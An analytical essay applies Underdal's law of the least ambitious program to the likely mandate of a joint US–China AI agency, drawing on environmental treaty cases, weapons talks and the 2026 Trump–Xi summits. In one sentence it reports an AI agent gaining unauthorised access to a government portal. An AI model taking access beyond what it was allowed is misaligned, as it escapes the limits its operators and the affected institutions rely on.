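# The Law of the Least Ambitious Program and the Mandate of a Joint US–China AI Agency

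## What an AI agency's mandate is and who must agree to it

An international AI agency would be a standing organisation through which governments jointly manage the risks of artificial intelligence, roughly as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material. No such agency exists with both the United States and China as members. The two countries lead AI development, so an agency that lacked either of them would miss many of the systems it was meant to deal with. An agency that included both might be unable to do anything that matters if Washington and Beijing must both consent.

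Arild Underdal, a Norwegian political scientist, argued in 1980 that, under certain conditions, states acting together go no further than the least enthusiastic of them will accept. Political scientists call this the law of the least ambitious program. How much this limit would leave an AI agency able to do depends on what governments might ask of it and how they would make decisions within it.

### Subjects and powers

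An agency's mandate is the list of subjects it may deal with and the powers its staff have over each. The subjects could include AI-assisted cyberattacks, the use of AI in the life sciences, or the place of AI in the command of nuclear weapons. The powers can differ from one subject to another. For example, governments could let an agency inspect laboratories for one danger but only pass on warnings about another.

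The popular phrase "an IAEA for AI" is therefore less specific than it seems. According to the literature review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), proposals modelled on the IAEA borrow functions as different as technical research, standards and safeguards (the checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use). Several also include functions from other bodies, such as the UN's climate science panel or its civil aviation organisation.

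It helps to arrange the powers as a ladder, by how much a government gives up when it grants them.

The least ambitious mandate covers only incident alerts: a government tells the others when one of its companies has had a serious accident with an AI system. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has asked countries to report both accidents and near misses so that they can learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Reporting an accident causes some embarrassment and may expose a weakness that somebody else could exploit.

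The next option is to exchange testing methods. Governments would show each other how they find out whether a model is dangerous, without necessarily sharing the results. According to *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, a page from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), Guterres has told delegates that "safety travels with the technology" when countries align on how to test systems and measure risk. Some methods are more sensitive than others. For example, a good test of whether a model can help build a weapon has to contain some knowledge of how to build it.

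Common standards require more agreement, because members must now settle on a text that describes what safe development involves. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) expects such standards to save national regulators from having to identify the necessary rules themselves, put some pressure on governments that lag, and reduce friction between countries whose rules differ. The International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Telecommunication Union do comparable work in their own fields. Each government remains responsible for applying the standards. The UN advisory body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) proposed that the UN go no further than a forum for discussing and agreeing on standards, though it noted that "an eventual agency" could use them as a basis for monitoring and verification.

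Inspection by outsiders can be more or less strict. According to Ho and colleagues, the aviation organisation and the International Maritime Organization monitor whether governments have adopted the right rules and, in some cases, whether they enforce them. The IAEA also examines nuclear sites themselves, using visits, environmental sampling and satellite images. One detailed plan for an International AI Agency, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), would have the agency set standards and monitor compliance from the start, and its auditors might later run tests inside data centres. Inspecting AI is politically difficult, and it is also technically difficult because nuclear inspectors measure physical quantities and AI capabilities offer nothing equivalent to measure. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) treats this as a problem that any "IAEA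 for AI" would have to solve first.

The most ambitious mandate would set binding limits on development, such as a rule that nobody may begin a training run above a certain size without approval. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites as precedents the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, which combine legal obligations with verification. In the nuclear case, the Non-Proliferation Treaty contains the states' promises, and the IAEA checks whether they keep them. An agency can therefore check compliance with a limit that it had no power to set.

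The order of the rungs is only approximate. In practice, inspection depends on the rung below it, because inspectors need a standard to inspect against. But governments can skip a rung. Two governments could promise each other never to let an AI system launch a nuclear weapon, and that limit would be binding even without inspection. The ladder also covers only functions that require something of members, so it leaves out one of the IAEA's main tasks, spreading nuclear research and access to its benefits.

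### How states decide

No legislature has authority over the United States and China, and a treaty normally binds only the states that accept it. This holds even for the IAEA, the agency that the proposals most often copy, which cannot compel a sovereign state. Its most intrusive inspections depend on a further agreement, the Additional Protocol, which is voluntary. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that the states that cause the most concern are therefore free to decline it.

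States negotiating with each other or meeting in an organisation can make decisions in several ways. Under unanimity, every party must vote for a proposal or expressly accept it. Under consensus, a proposal passes if no party formally objects. Under majority voting, a proposal passes if it gets enough votes, and the losing side is bound by the result unless the treaty lets it opt out.

Consensus, unlike unanimity, lets a reluctant government disagree with a proposal without blocking it. *Unanimity or standing aside?* (Rietig, Peringer and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three responses to a proposal under consensus: a state can support it, oppose it, or stand aside, which means voicing its disagreement and letting the others proceed. A state may stand aside because the matter is minor to it or because it has obtained something elsewhere in return. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea likewise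 defines consensus as "the absence of any formal objection".

In practice, the option of standing aside can disappear. Rietig and colleagues studied the UN climate negotiations, where the parties have never managed to adopt their rules of procedure and work by consensus out of habit. Chairs there have mostly read consensus as unanimity, which in effect gives each of more than 190 countries a veto. In Bonn in June 2019, the chair of a stalled meeting suggested continuing without observers, but dropped the idea when one negotiator objected without giving a substantive reason. On other occasions, chairs have declared a consensus over a state's protests. A chair might try that with a small delegation, but it is hard to imagine anyone trying it with the United States or China, and if someone did, that government could refuse to carry out the decision.

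Majority voting is fairly common in international bodies. *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006) lists the European Union's Council of Ministers, the UN General Assembly, the International Whaling Commission and the UN Security Council among the bodies that use it. A Security Council decision needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from any of the five permanent members. The United States and China are both permanent members, so this rule protects each of them as well as unanimity would. Majority voting still requires a state's consent, but the state gives it earlier, by joining a treaty that allows others to outvote it.

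Hovi and Sprinz reproduce figures on how often states agree to that. The figures come from the International Regimes Database, which records how international environmental agreements work and separates the rules in treaties from the rules delegates actually follow.

| Decision rule | Laid down in the treaty | Followed in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 443 (27%) | 275 (21%) |
| Consensus | 330 (20%) | 754 (58%) |
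| Qualified majority | 360 (22%) | 104 (8%) |
| Simple majority | 55 (3%) | 15 (1%) |
| Other weighted or unweighted voting | 47 (3%) | 5 (under 1%) |
| Right to opt out or file an objection | 166 (10%) | 95 (7%) |
| No decision rule | 233 (14%) | 43 (3%) |
| All rules recorded | 1,634 | 1,291 |

Unanimity and consensus together make up 47% of the formal rules and 79% of the rules in use. Consensus accounts for all of the increase, since strict unanimity is rarer in practice than on paper. Simple and qualified majorities fall from about a quarter of the rules on paper to about a tenth in practice. Delegations often seem to have the right to call a vote but prefer not to use it, presumably because a state that loses a vote may comply badly or leave.

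One part of an agreement can have several decision rules, so these percentages are shares of rules, not of treaties. The data are also two decades old and cover only the environment. An AI agency would touch on military secrets and some of the world's most valuable companies, so governments would probably guard their consent more closely than they do over fisheries or air pollution, though the database cannot show this.

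### Depth and breadth

Whether an agency does "anything that matters" depends on the depth of the agreement behind it, which is how far the agreement makes states act differently from how they would have acted without it. Depth is hard to measure because no one can observe what states would have done otherwise, and the wording of a treaty is a poor guide to it. A rule can sound strict and cover a grave subject but have almost no depth, because it requires only what governments were going to do anyway. For example, if both governments already intend to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands, a treaty requiring it may reassure each about the other, but it will change little about what either does.

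An agreement's breadth can mean the number of states in it (breadth of membership) or the number of matters it deals with (breadth of subject). The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, was very broad in membership. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that, according to Guterres, 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. A treaty between only the United States and China that dealt only with the size of training runs would be about as narrow as an international agreement can get in both senses, but it could be far deeper than anything a dialogue as large as Geneva's is likely to produce.

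Applying Underdal's law requires comparing how ambitious programs are. Hovi and Sprinz call one program more ambitious than another if, other things equal, it involves more cooperation, which can mean more parties, more subjects, stricter rules or more authority for a central body. They admit that other things are seldom equal. When one proposal covers more subjects and another has stricter rules, it may be far from clear which is more ambitious. This is a practical problem for an AI agency, since its founders may have to choose between a long list of subjects with weak powers and a short list with strong ones.

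### The position at the end of 2026

On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres called on governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, "within the next year", according to *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), an AFP report published in The Express Tribune. A report by the UN's own news service, reprinted by allAfrica, quotes him the same day asking only that states "begin discussions" on one. The second request is considerably weaker, because a government could satisfy it by attending a meeting.

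The proposal's content is fairly high up the ladder. It includes shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, standards, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. Independent evaluation and oversight would amount to a form of inspection if companies or governments could not refuse the evaluators access, but Guterres did not specify that. He proposed no limit on development, although he said that AI models cannot evolve faster than the capacity to control their safety.

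The UN currently has two bodies devoted to AI, and Guterres pointed to both when he repeated his appeal to the Security Council on 24 November. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), the Global Dialogue gives every country a voice, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives them all the same evidence to work from. Discussion and evidence are useful to an agency, but they belong at the bottom of the ladder or just below it.

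Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will be responsible for the one-year deadline. The 2026 US–China talks on AI have not produced a joint agency. AFP called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the two countries compete for the lead. That is a journalist's judgement, and it concerns regulation, which is among the more ambitious mandates an agency could have. Two rivals can have good reasons to refuse inspections and still want information about each other's accidents.

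## Underdal's law and the assumptions behind it

Underdal set out the law in *The politics of international fisheries management* (1980), a book about the north-east Atlantic. According to the law, which Hovi and Sprinz quote, if states can establish international management only when all significant parties agree, and if they consider the proposal "only on its own merits", then "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party".

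### The fisheries case

Several states fish the same stocks in the north-east Atlantic. Each keeps the profit from its own catch, all share the loss if a stock declines, and no higher authority can impose quotas on them. Victor (2016) writes in *What the Framework Convention on Climate Change Teaches Us About Cooperation* that the variables that mattered most in Underdal's study were the number of players in a negotiation and the conflicts between their preferences. These matter because each additional state whose consent is necessary may be the least enthusiastic one, and the more the states disagree, the further the least enthusiastic state will be from the rest.

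Fisheries in the northeast Atlantic still have this problem. The Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies fisheries as sustainable, says catches have exceeded scientific advice for many years because governments have not agreed on quota shares (MSC 2023). Mongabay's *Leaders fail to address overfishing near Europe at fraught international meeting* (2024) reports that members of the regional fisheries commission met in London in November 2024 and again did nothing about the overfishing of mackerel and herring. Undercurrent News' *New report posits way forward for northeast Atlantic pelagics sharing* (2023) reports that a study commissioned by the MSC recommends replacing consensus with majority voting.

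These failures fit the law only loosely. The governments disagree over how to divide the fish, and they might all accept a lower total catch if they could settle that. A dispute over shares can leave states with less cooperation than even the least enthusiastic of them would accept.

### The argument step by step

Underdal's starting point was that states make most international decisions by negotiating agreements, so a decision usually needs the consent of every state it will bind.

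Underdal also assumes that states are purposive, meaning that a government works out what it expects from each option and takes its position accordingly. His phrase was "intendedly rational", which leaves room for mistakes.

The law also assumes that each state cares only about its own payoffs and is indifferent to what the others gain. Underdal regarded these assumptions as helpful simplifications and did not claim they were literally true. Two rivals in AI could easily violate this last one, since a government that fears falling behind may count the other's gain as its own loss. Its limit would then be lower than the law's premises suggest, but the rest of the argument would still hold.

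The condition that states judge a proposal on its own merits excludes payments for consent and bargains in which a government gives way on one subject to get something on another. Underdal knew that arguments, side payments and political pressure sometimes change a reluctant government's mind, but he thought the international system favoured the opponents of new measures because it "places the burden of proof on those parties who favor international management".

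The law also implicitly assumes that if talks fail, each state goes back to deciding for itself. Hovi and Sprinz, who spell out this premise, suspect that Underdal assumed it because he was thinking mainly of new institutions, where there is no earlier agreement to fall back on.

The conclusion follows from these premises together. Suppose three states are negotiating a cut in their catches. The largest cut that each would still prefer to no agreement is 40% for state A, 25% for B and 10% for C. If A proposes 25%, C refuses. C does not care how much A and B would gain, and they can neither pay it to accept nor outvote it. A and B therefore settle for 10%, which they still prefer to no agreement. In symbols, if Lᵢ is the limit of state *i*, a program of size *x* can pass only if *x* ≤ Lᵢ for every state, so the largest program that can pass is min(L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ).

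The example assumes that A and B would rather have a small cut than none. But A might walk out if it decided that a 10% cut would calm public opinion without saving the fish. The law therefore gives an upper limit on cooperation, which states may not reach.

### Whose limit counts, and how low it is

In 1998 Underdal qualified the law by adding that only pivotal parties, the states that the others cannot do without, have a veto in practice. If C catches hardly any fish, A and B can agree on 25% between themselves and ignore C. The minimum in the formula should therefore cover only the pivotal states.

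Which states are pivotal depends on the context, and even a superpower may not be. Hovi and Sprinz point out that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change entered into force although the United States had repudiated it. But a treaty can take effect without a state and still be of little use. Victor argues that Kyoto's reliance on a smaller group of supposedly more ambitious countries could not succeed for long, because most of the growth in emissions was happening outside that group. For an AI agency, too, the relevant test is whether the agreement would be worth having without the government in question.

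The law is less pessimistic than its name suggests, because "least ambitious" compares the parties, and the least ambitious of them may be willing to do a great deal. Hovi and Sprinz quote a German general's version of the same idea, "the slowest ship sets the pace of the entire convoy", and the slowest ship may still be fast. If one government would accept binding limits on AI development and the other would go no further than inspections, the law would allow an agency with inspectors, which is a demanding mandate.

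This is also why we can't use the law to predict what a joint AI agency would do without evidence of what each government would accept. In Victor's account of the UN climate convention, nearly every country took part and their preferences differed so widely that only a watered-down universal agreement was possible. An agency with two pivotal members has fewer limits to satisfy, but either limit could be very low.

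### Ambition and the status quo

Hovi and Sprinz distinguish two meanings of ambition. The first, which they adopt and the ladder of powers also uses, is the amount of cooperation. In the second, a program is ambitious if it departs radically from the status quo. Suppose that states already have some regulation, and one proposal would add to it while another would abolish the same amount. Both are equally far from the status quo, so they are equally ambitious in the second sense. In the first sense, adding rules is more ambitious than doing nothing, which is more ambitious than abolishing rules.

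The choice determines whether Underdal had a distinct theory. If ambition means distance from the status quo, the least ambitious program is always to leave things as they are. Two other well-known theories already predict something close to that.

The political scientist George Tsebelis studies veto players, the people or bodies whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Change is possible only if there is an alternative that all of them prefer to the existing policy. Adding a veto player can make change harder but never easier, and change becomes harder as the players' preferred policies move further apart. When several alternatives would pass, a player that controls the agenda can choose the one it likes best. Tsebelis does not predict that this will be the smallest program. His theory is mainly about whether change can happen. It allows for policies that differ in several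 respects, whereas Underdal's law requires an analyst to rank them all from less to more ambitious.

Fritz Scharpf described the joint-decision trap in 1988, after comparing the European Community with West German federalism. The trap arises when a central authority needs the unanimous or nearly unanimous agreement of its member governments to act. An old policy then survives for as long as one member prefers it, even if changing circumstances have made it a bad one. The members may also have lost the ability to act on their own, leaving them stuck with a policy that most of them dislike.

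When no agreement exists, these theories are hard to tell apart from Underdal's law, because the status quo is also the lowest level of cooperation. Their predictions differ once an agreement is in force. Suppose an earlier government of state C accepted a 25% cut in catches and its successor wants to reduce the cut to 10%. The successor's program is the least ambitious one available, but C cannot change the agreement without the consent of A and B. If they refuse, the 25% cut stays in force, as Tsebelis and Scharpf would expect.

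### Testing the law

Underdal's law becomes true by definition if an analyst infers what a state was willing to accept from what it signed, because every agreement will then match the limit of its least willing party. Testing the law requires evidence of each party's limit that predates the outcome. Public statements are weak evidence, because negotiators have good reasons to sound less willing than they are. Confidential papers are better, but governments tend to keep them secret for decades.

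#### Britain and acid rain

Such papers exist for Britain's part in the Large Combustion Plant Directive, a European Community law on the power-station emissions that cause acid rain. In 1983 the European Commission proposed that member states cut sulphur dioxide emissions from large plants by 60% by 1995. Ministers had to agree unanimously. Britain, which generated about 80% of its electricity from coal, led the opposition.

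Ramus (1991), in *The Large Combustion Plant Directive*, describes how the Commission tried to isolate Britain by promising temporary exemptions to Britain's allies, Luxembourg, Greece and Ireland. The strategy stopped making sense in 1986, when Spain and Portugal joined the Community and gave Britain two more potential allies. By June 1988, however, Britain was again alone, the only member that could not accept the proposed targets for sulphur dioxide from existing plants.

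In public, Britain gave little sign that it would change its position. In March 1988 a minister called compromise proposals from West Germany, which was chairing the talks, "unrealistic" (UK Parliament, 1988). Britain's formal position was a 30% cut in its total sulphur dioxide emissions by the end of the 1990s.

Britain's private position was quite different. *Acid Rain* (1988), a file of confidential British government papers, includes a minute of 8 June in which Nicholas Ridley, the environment secretary, asked colleagues for permission to make a deal. Ridley wanted a later date or a smaller cut than the Germans proposed, but was ready to accept their 70% cut by 2003 if it proved "absolutely necessary" and Britain's other concerns were met.

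This was partly because research had strengthened the case for cutting emissions, including to protect British lakes. Ridley also thought that if the negotiations failed, other governments would blame Britain, and the Germans would return to harder demands once they no longer held the chair. The Commission might also start legal proceedings under an existing directive on industrial air pollution. The government was also preparing to privatise the electricity industry, and with a settled directive, investors would know what pollution controls to expect.

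Other ministers disagreed. The minister of state for energy doubted that the additional cost, about £1 billion, was worth paying. The Chancellor called Ridley's proposal "a complete nonsense". Treasury officials still prepared a fallback in case the ministers' meeting on 15 June favoured a deal. The Treasury would then prefer that Britain promise more by 1998 in exchange for a later or lower final target, such as 60% or 65% by 2003.

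The member states' ministers reached agreement the next day. UK Parliament's *Environment Council* records the cuts that Britain accepted, and the other figures in the table come from *Acid Rain*. All the figures are reductions in sulphur dioxide emissions from existing large plants, compared with 1980.

| Deadline | Expected under existing British policy | German opening bid | Most that Ridley proposed to accept | Agreed in June 1988 |
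|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 21–22% | 26% | No figure | 20% |
| 1998 | 39–41% | 46% | 46% | 40% |
| 2003 | 45–49% | 70% | 70% | 60% |

Ramus concludes that Britain's targets closely matched its existing programme, while the government told Parliament that meeting them would take a "very substantial additional effort". The table partly supports both claims. The targets for 1993 and 1998 required almost nothing new, but the 2003 target went well beyond existing policy. The chairman of the state electricity generator had warned that a 60% cut would mean fitting three more power stations with sulphur-removal equipment, at a cost of about £700 million.

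Hovi and Sprinz present Britain's concession as contrary to what both the joint-decision trap and Underdal's law predict. It is certainly a problem for the joint-decision trap, since a government that could have kept the status quo gave it up. It is a much smaller problem for Underdal's law, because Britain agreed to less than Ridley had been willing to accept, and the deal was no more demanding than the Treasury's fallback position. The least enthusiastic party appears to have gone past its limit only if that limit is judged by Britain's public position or by the views of the ministers who opposed any deal.

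The case does show that a state's limit can change. Britain's rose partly because failure would not have simply meant a return to individual action. Britain would still have faced the older directive and the Commission's lawyers. The quarrel in London also shows that a state's limit can depend on who wins an argument at home, which the assumption of a purposive state leaves out.

The deal also gave each state its own target, a device that the simple version of the law leaves out. Greece, Portugal and Ireland could increase their emissions, while West Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands expected to reach their targets early. Britain's reluctance therefore held down its own obligation more than theirs. Separate targets are less useful when one state will act only if another does the same, as two military rivals might insist.

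#### Catalytic converters

The Community's dispute over catalytic converters, which clean car exhaust, comes closer to an experiment. Governments first negotiated under unanimity, and in the late 1980s they deadlocked over the rules for small cars. Enough of them opposed strict standards to hold out together. The decision rule then changed to qualified majority voting, and in 1989 the Community adopted the stricter standard.

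Hovi and Sprinz count this against Underdal's law as well, but the law applies only where every significant party must agree. It seems fairer to treat the case as evidence that this condition matters, since the reluctant governments lost their veto when the voting rule changed, though the subject was the same. The evidence is weak because other things changed too. Ramus notes that the European Parliament had gained influence over the legislation and that the directive did not require anyone to refit existing cars. A qualified majority was enough because the directive counted as a product standard for the common market, while the power-station directive still needed unanimity.

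#### Autonomous weapons

In November 2026, parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide what to do about weapons that can find and attack targets with little or no human oversight. The convention has 128 parties and makes decisions by consensus. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International. The parties promised to develop rules within two years but did not decide whether the rules will be binding.

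*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026), a critical account by a supporter of binding rules, traces the drafts through the week. A clear majority at first backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". During Friday night the majority gave up the word "protocol". It first accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then one without that presumption. At about two in the morning the draft no longer specified whether the instrument would be binding, but Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both phrases had been removed, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

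This is very close to what the law predicts. The majority kept weakening its proposal until the last objector dropped its objection, and then adopted what remained. One diplomat from a country that favoured new laws told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse". State A would feel roughly the same about a 10% cut.

The evidence for Russia's limit is weaker than the evidence for Britain's. Delegates said in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions to agree to any negotiations, but that could have been a bargaining tactic. Press reports do show that Russia's reluctance predated the decision. On the Friday, The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) named Russia among the countries that were stalling and said that negotiators were considering a non-binding deal. Løvold blames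 the United States as well as Russia, and it is unclear how much further the Americans would have gone if Russia had given way.

The Geneva talks also illustrate the difference between holding a formal veto and being a pivotal party. Under consensus, any of the 128 states could have blocked the text. If the majority now writes a treaty elsewhere, as some observers suggest, no single state will be able to block it, but it may not bind the states that matter most. An AFP report in The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), describes the United States and Russia as reluctant countries that already have the technology.

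### The objections of Hovi and Sprinz

Hovi and Sprinz accept the logic of the law but make four objections to applying it widely:

- Many international bodies decide by some form of majority vote, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer can when they tighten existing controls.
- When talks fail, an existing arrangement often continues, so states do not always go back to acting alone.
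- Unanimity can protect an ambitious rule that already exists, because those who want to weaken it also need everyone's consent.
- The order in which states vote on rival proposals can decide which one wins, and under unanimity it may even be the most ambitious.

The second and third objections mainly concern institutions that already exist. Hovi and Sprinz think the law applies to the adoption of new ones, and a joint US–China AI agency would be new. Majority voting would not help found it, since neither government has agreed to let anyone outvote it on AI. Its initial mandate would therefore depend on what Washington and Beijing are each willing to accept, unless one gets something in return on another issue.

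## What the United States and China have accepted, and the mandate the law predicts

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Their governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. According to American officials, the two leaders also agreed that humans should be involved in major military decisions and that some minimum guardrails would be good. These agreements are probably the best public evidence of what each government would accept in a joint agency, though they leave a great deal open.

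### The record from May to November

Officials from the two governments had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Xi and President Biden affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the 2026 talks began, describes the Lima statement as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. China seemed to treat it mainly as a way to stabilise relations, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, while the Americans treated it as a way to manage security risks.

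The Beijing summit revived the idea. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit listed deals on aircraft, farm goods and rare earths and announced a joint Board of Trade and Board of Investment, but did not mention AI. Two days later, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said the leaders had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

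In May, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the talks could begin within four to eight weeks and would aim to keep powerful AI models away from non-state actors. By late July, the two sides had not settled the dates, place or agenda (Quartz, 2026), and Beijing still had to decide which ministries to send. It wanted technical exchanges and was less interested in political talks.

Bessent discussed the subject with Chinese officials on the weekend before the September summit. The United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The summit led both governments to announce something close to that, a bilateral communication channel for incidents, along with a dialogue to exchange views on the "risks and benefits" of AI.

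*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical. The White House wrote that the next exchange would take place "by" November, and the Chinese State Council wrote "in" November. The other difference is the name of the technology, a minor matter on which the two governments still could not publish matching accounts. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence" (SI), the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". The Chinese text kept "AI", as did Xinhua's first bulletin on the agreement, *Urgent* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 29 September announced that Trump had signed an order that day replacing the older term.

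Neither announcement defined "incident". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. In June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. If an American company's agent did this again, officials could not tell from the September texts whether Washington should inform Beijing.

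On 10 November, Bessent described what he wanted from the next meeting. He said the two sides "also expect to exchange best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. He spoke of the alert channel as already agreed, but the exchange of testing methods, the second rung of the ladder, was still only an American expectation.

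Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they both thought it was good to have at least "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He added that they had not discussed what the minimum would be.

Bessent gave a more specific account the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), another Reuters report, he says the leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then says that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", which is a weaker rule. An AI system that chose a single drone's target without human involvement would break the first rule but might well not break the second, because one drone strike is hardly a major military action. Even the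 second rule would go beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

Both of these claims come from the American side. In Xinhua's Russian-language account of the meeting, *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), Xi calls on the two countries to increase contacts and coordination, prevent the risks of AI and always keep it under human control. Xi's sentence is compatible with what Trump and Bessent said, but it is more general and doesn't mention guardrails or weapons. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole.

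### How far Trump's position moved

On 24 September, the day he received Xi at the White House, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this to mean that he still opposed guardrails, and contrasted him with Xi, who seemed somewhat open to setting boundaries. But in Beijing's account of their meeting, Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026), Trump says that AI bears on the future of humanity and that the two countries should strengthen cooperation on it.

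Five days later, however, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, because that would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors. He added that the United States was ahead of every other country and that he wanted it to stay there, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. He had also called fears that AI threatens humanity a "hoax".

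By 19 November he favoured minimum guardrails but still opposed international regulation. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he said in Shenzhen that day that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI. The two positions are consistent if the guardrails are promises between two governments or rules that each country adopts for itself, but not if they require an international body with authority over American companies.

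The size of the change depends on what "minimum guardrails" means, and Trump and Xi did not define the term. Trump may have given up very little if it refers only to the military understanding that Bessent described, but he gave up a long-held position if it refers to safety tests that companies must pass before they release a model. Nobody outside the meeting can tell which reading is right, and perhaps the participants couldn't either.

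The reasons for the change are also unclear, but he was under some pressure at home. KSL's report cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from mid-September in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. Several heads of AI companies had asked for stricter regulation. Underdal's law predicts an outcome from each government's limit but does not explain what sets or changes that limit, so a prediction based on Trump's position in September could have been out of date by November.

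Trump's officials do not all talk the same way either. Bessent said on 10 November that as SI advances, the two countries will need to take on new areas of risk management. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". These statements are reconcilable, since managing risks with one rival falls far short of global governance. But they suggest that the American limit would depend partly on who was negotiating, much as Britain's limit on acid rain depended on whether the environment secretary or the Treasury won.

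### What each government resists

The United States is clearest in its opposition to any international body that could tell American companies what to do. Kratsios said that it rejects any attempt to build "a globalist scheme of control", and according to Stan it has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. However, it does not seem to mind shared principles. Domino Theory reported that the United States and China both signed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies at a G20 meeting shortly before the September talks.

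It also refuses to give China better access to computing power. Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies can rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said afterwards that the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence was still Nvidia's H200, which is in the company's second tier. He also argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models.

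Beijing objects to these controls. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries should use their respective strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other. Wang Yi, the foreign minister, said after the summit that the United States should treat Chinese companies fairly, according to PTI's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). Neither man said that cooperation on AI safety depended on chips. But Beijing wants the controls lifted, so it would probably raise them in any negotiation over an agency.

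China's calls for safety do not mean that it wants AI to develop more slowly. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for pacing frontier AI development in cooperation with China, while warning that China must not become the dominant AI power. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that the Chinese leadership and state-backed media dismissed his warnings as fearmongering that would give the United States an advantage. Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a conspiracy to give China an advantage. A country that is behind has reason to distrust a slowdown because it might keep that country behind, while the leader may distrust one because it could let the others catch up.

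Inspection is harder to assess. Neither the September announcements nor Xi's remarks in Xinhua's account of the White House meeting mention it. Xi's reference to territorial integrity at that meeting was about Taiwan. His repeated phrase about keeping AI under human control is as consistent with each government supervising its own companies and admitting no outside inspectors as it is with an agency that has inspectors. Sounding keener on safety than Trump is not enough to count him as a supporter of inspections, and he shouldn't be counted as an opponent without a statement to that effect.

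Which government is less willing therefore seems to depend on the subject. The United States is less willing to accept global rules or share chips. The United States proposed incident alerts, and China agreed. China wanted to keep the talks technical. Both governments might refuse some proposals, such as limits on development, for opposite reasons.

### One scale or two lists

In the fisheries example, three states disagreed only about how large a cut in their catches to accept, so the outcome was the smallest cut that any of them set as its limit. The ladder of powers can work the same way. Suppose one government would accept powers up to common standards, and the other only up to the exchange of testing methods. If each accepts every rung below its limit, they agree on alerts and the exchange of testing methods. The less willing government gets everything it wanted, and the other gets part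 of what it wanted.

This only works if both governments rank the options in the same order. If one dislikes alerts but likes inspections, and the other has the opposite preference, neither is less ambitious overall. If each item needs the consent of both, only the items acceptable to both can pass.

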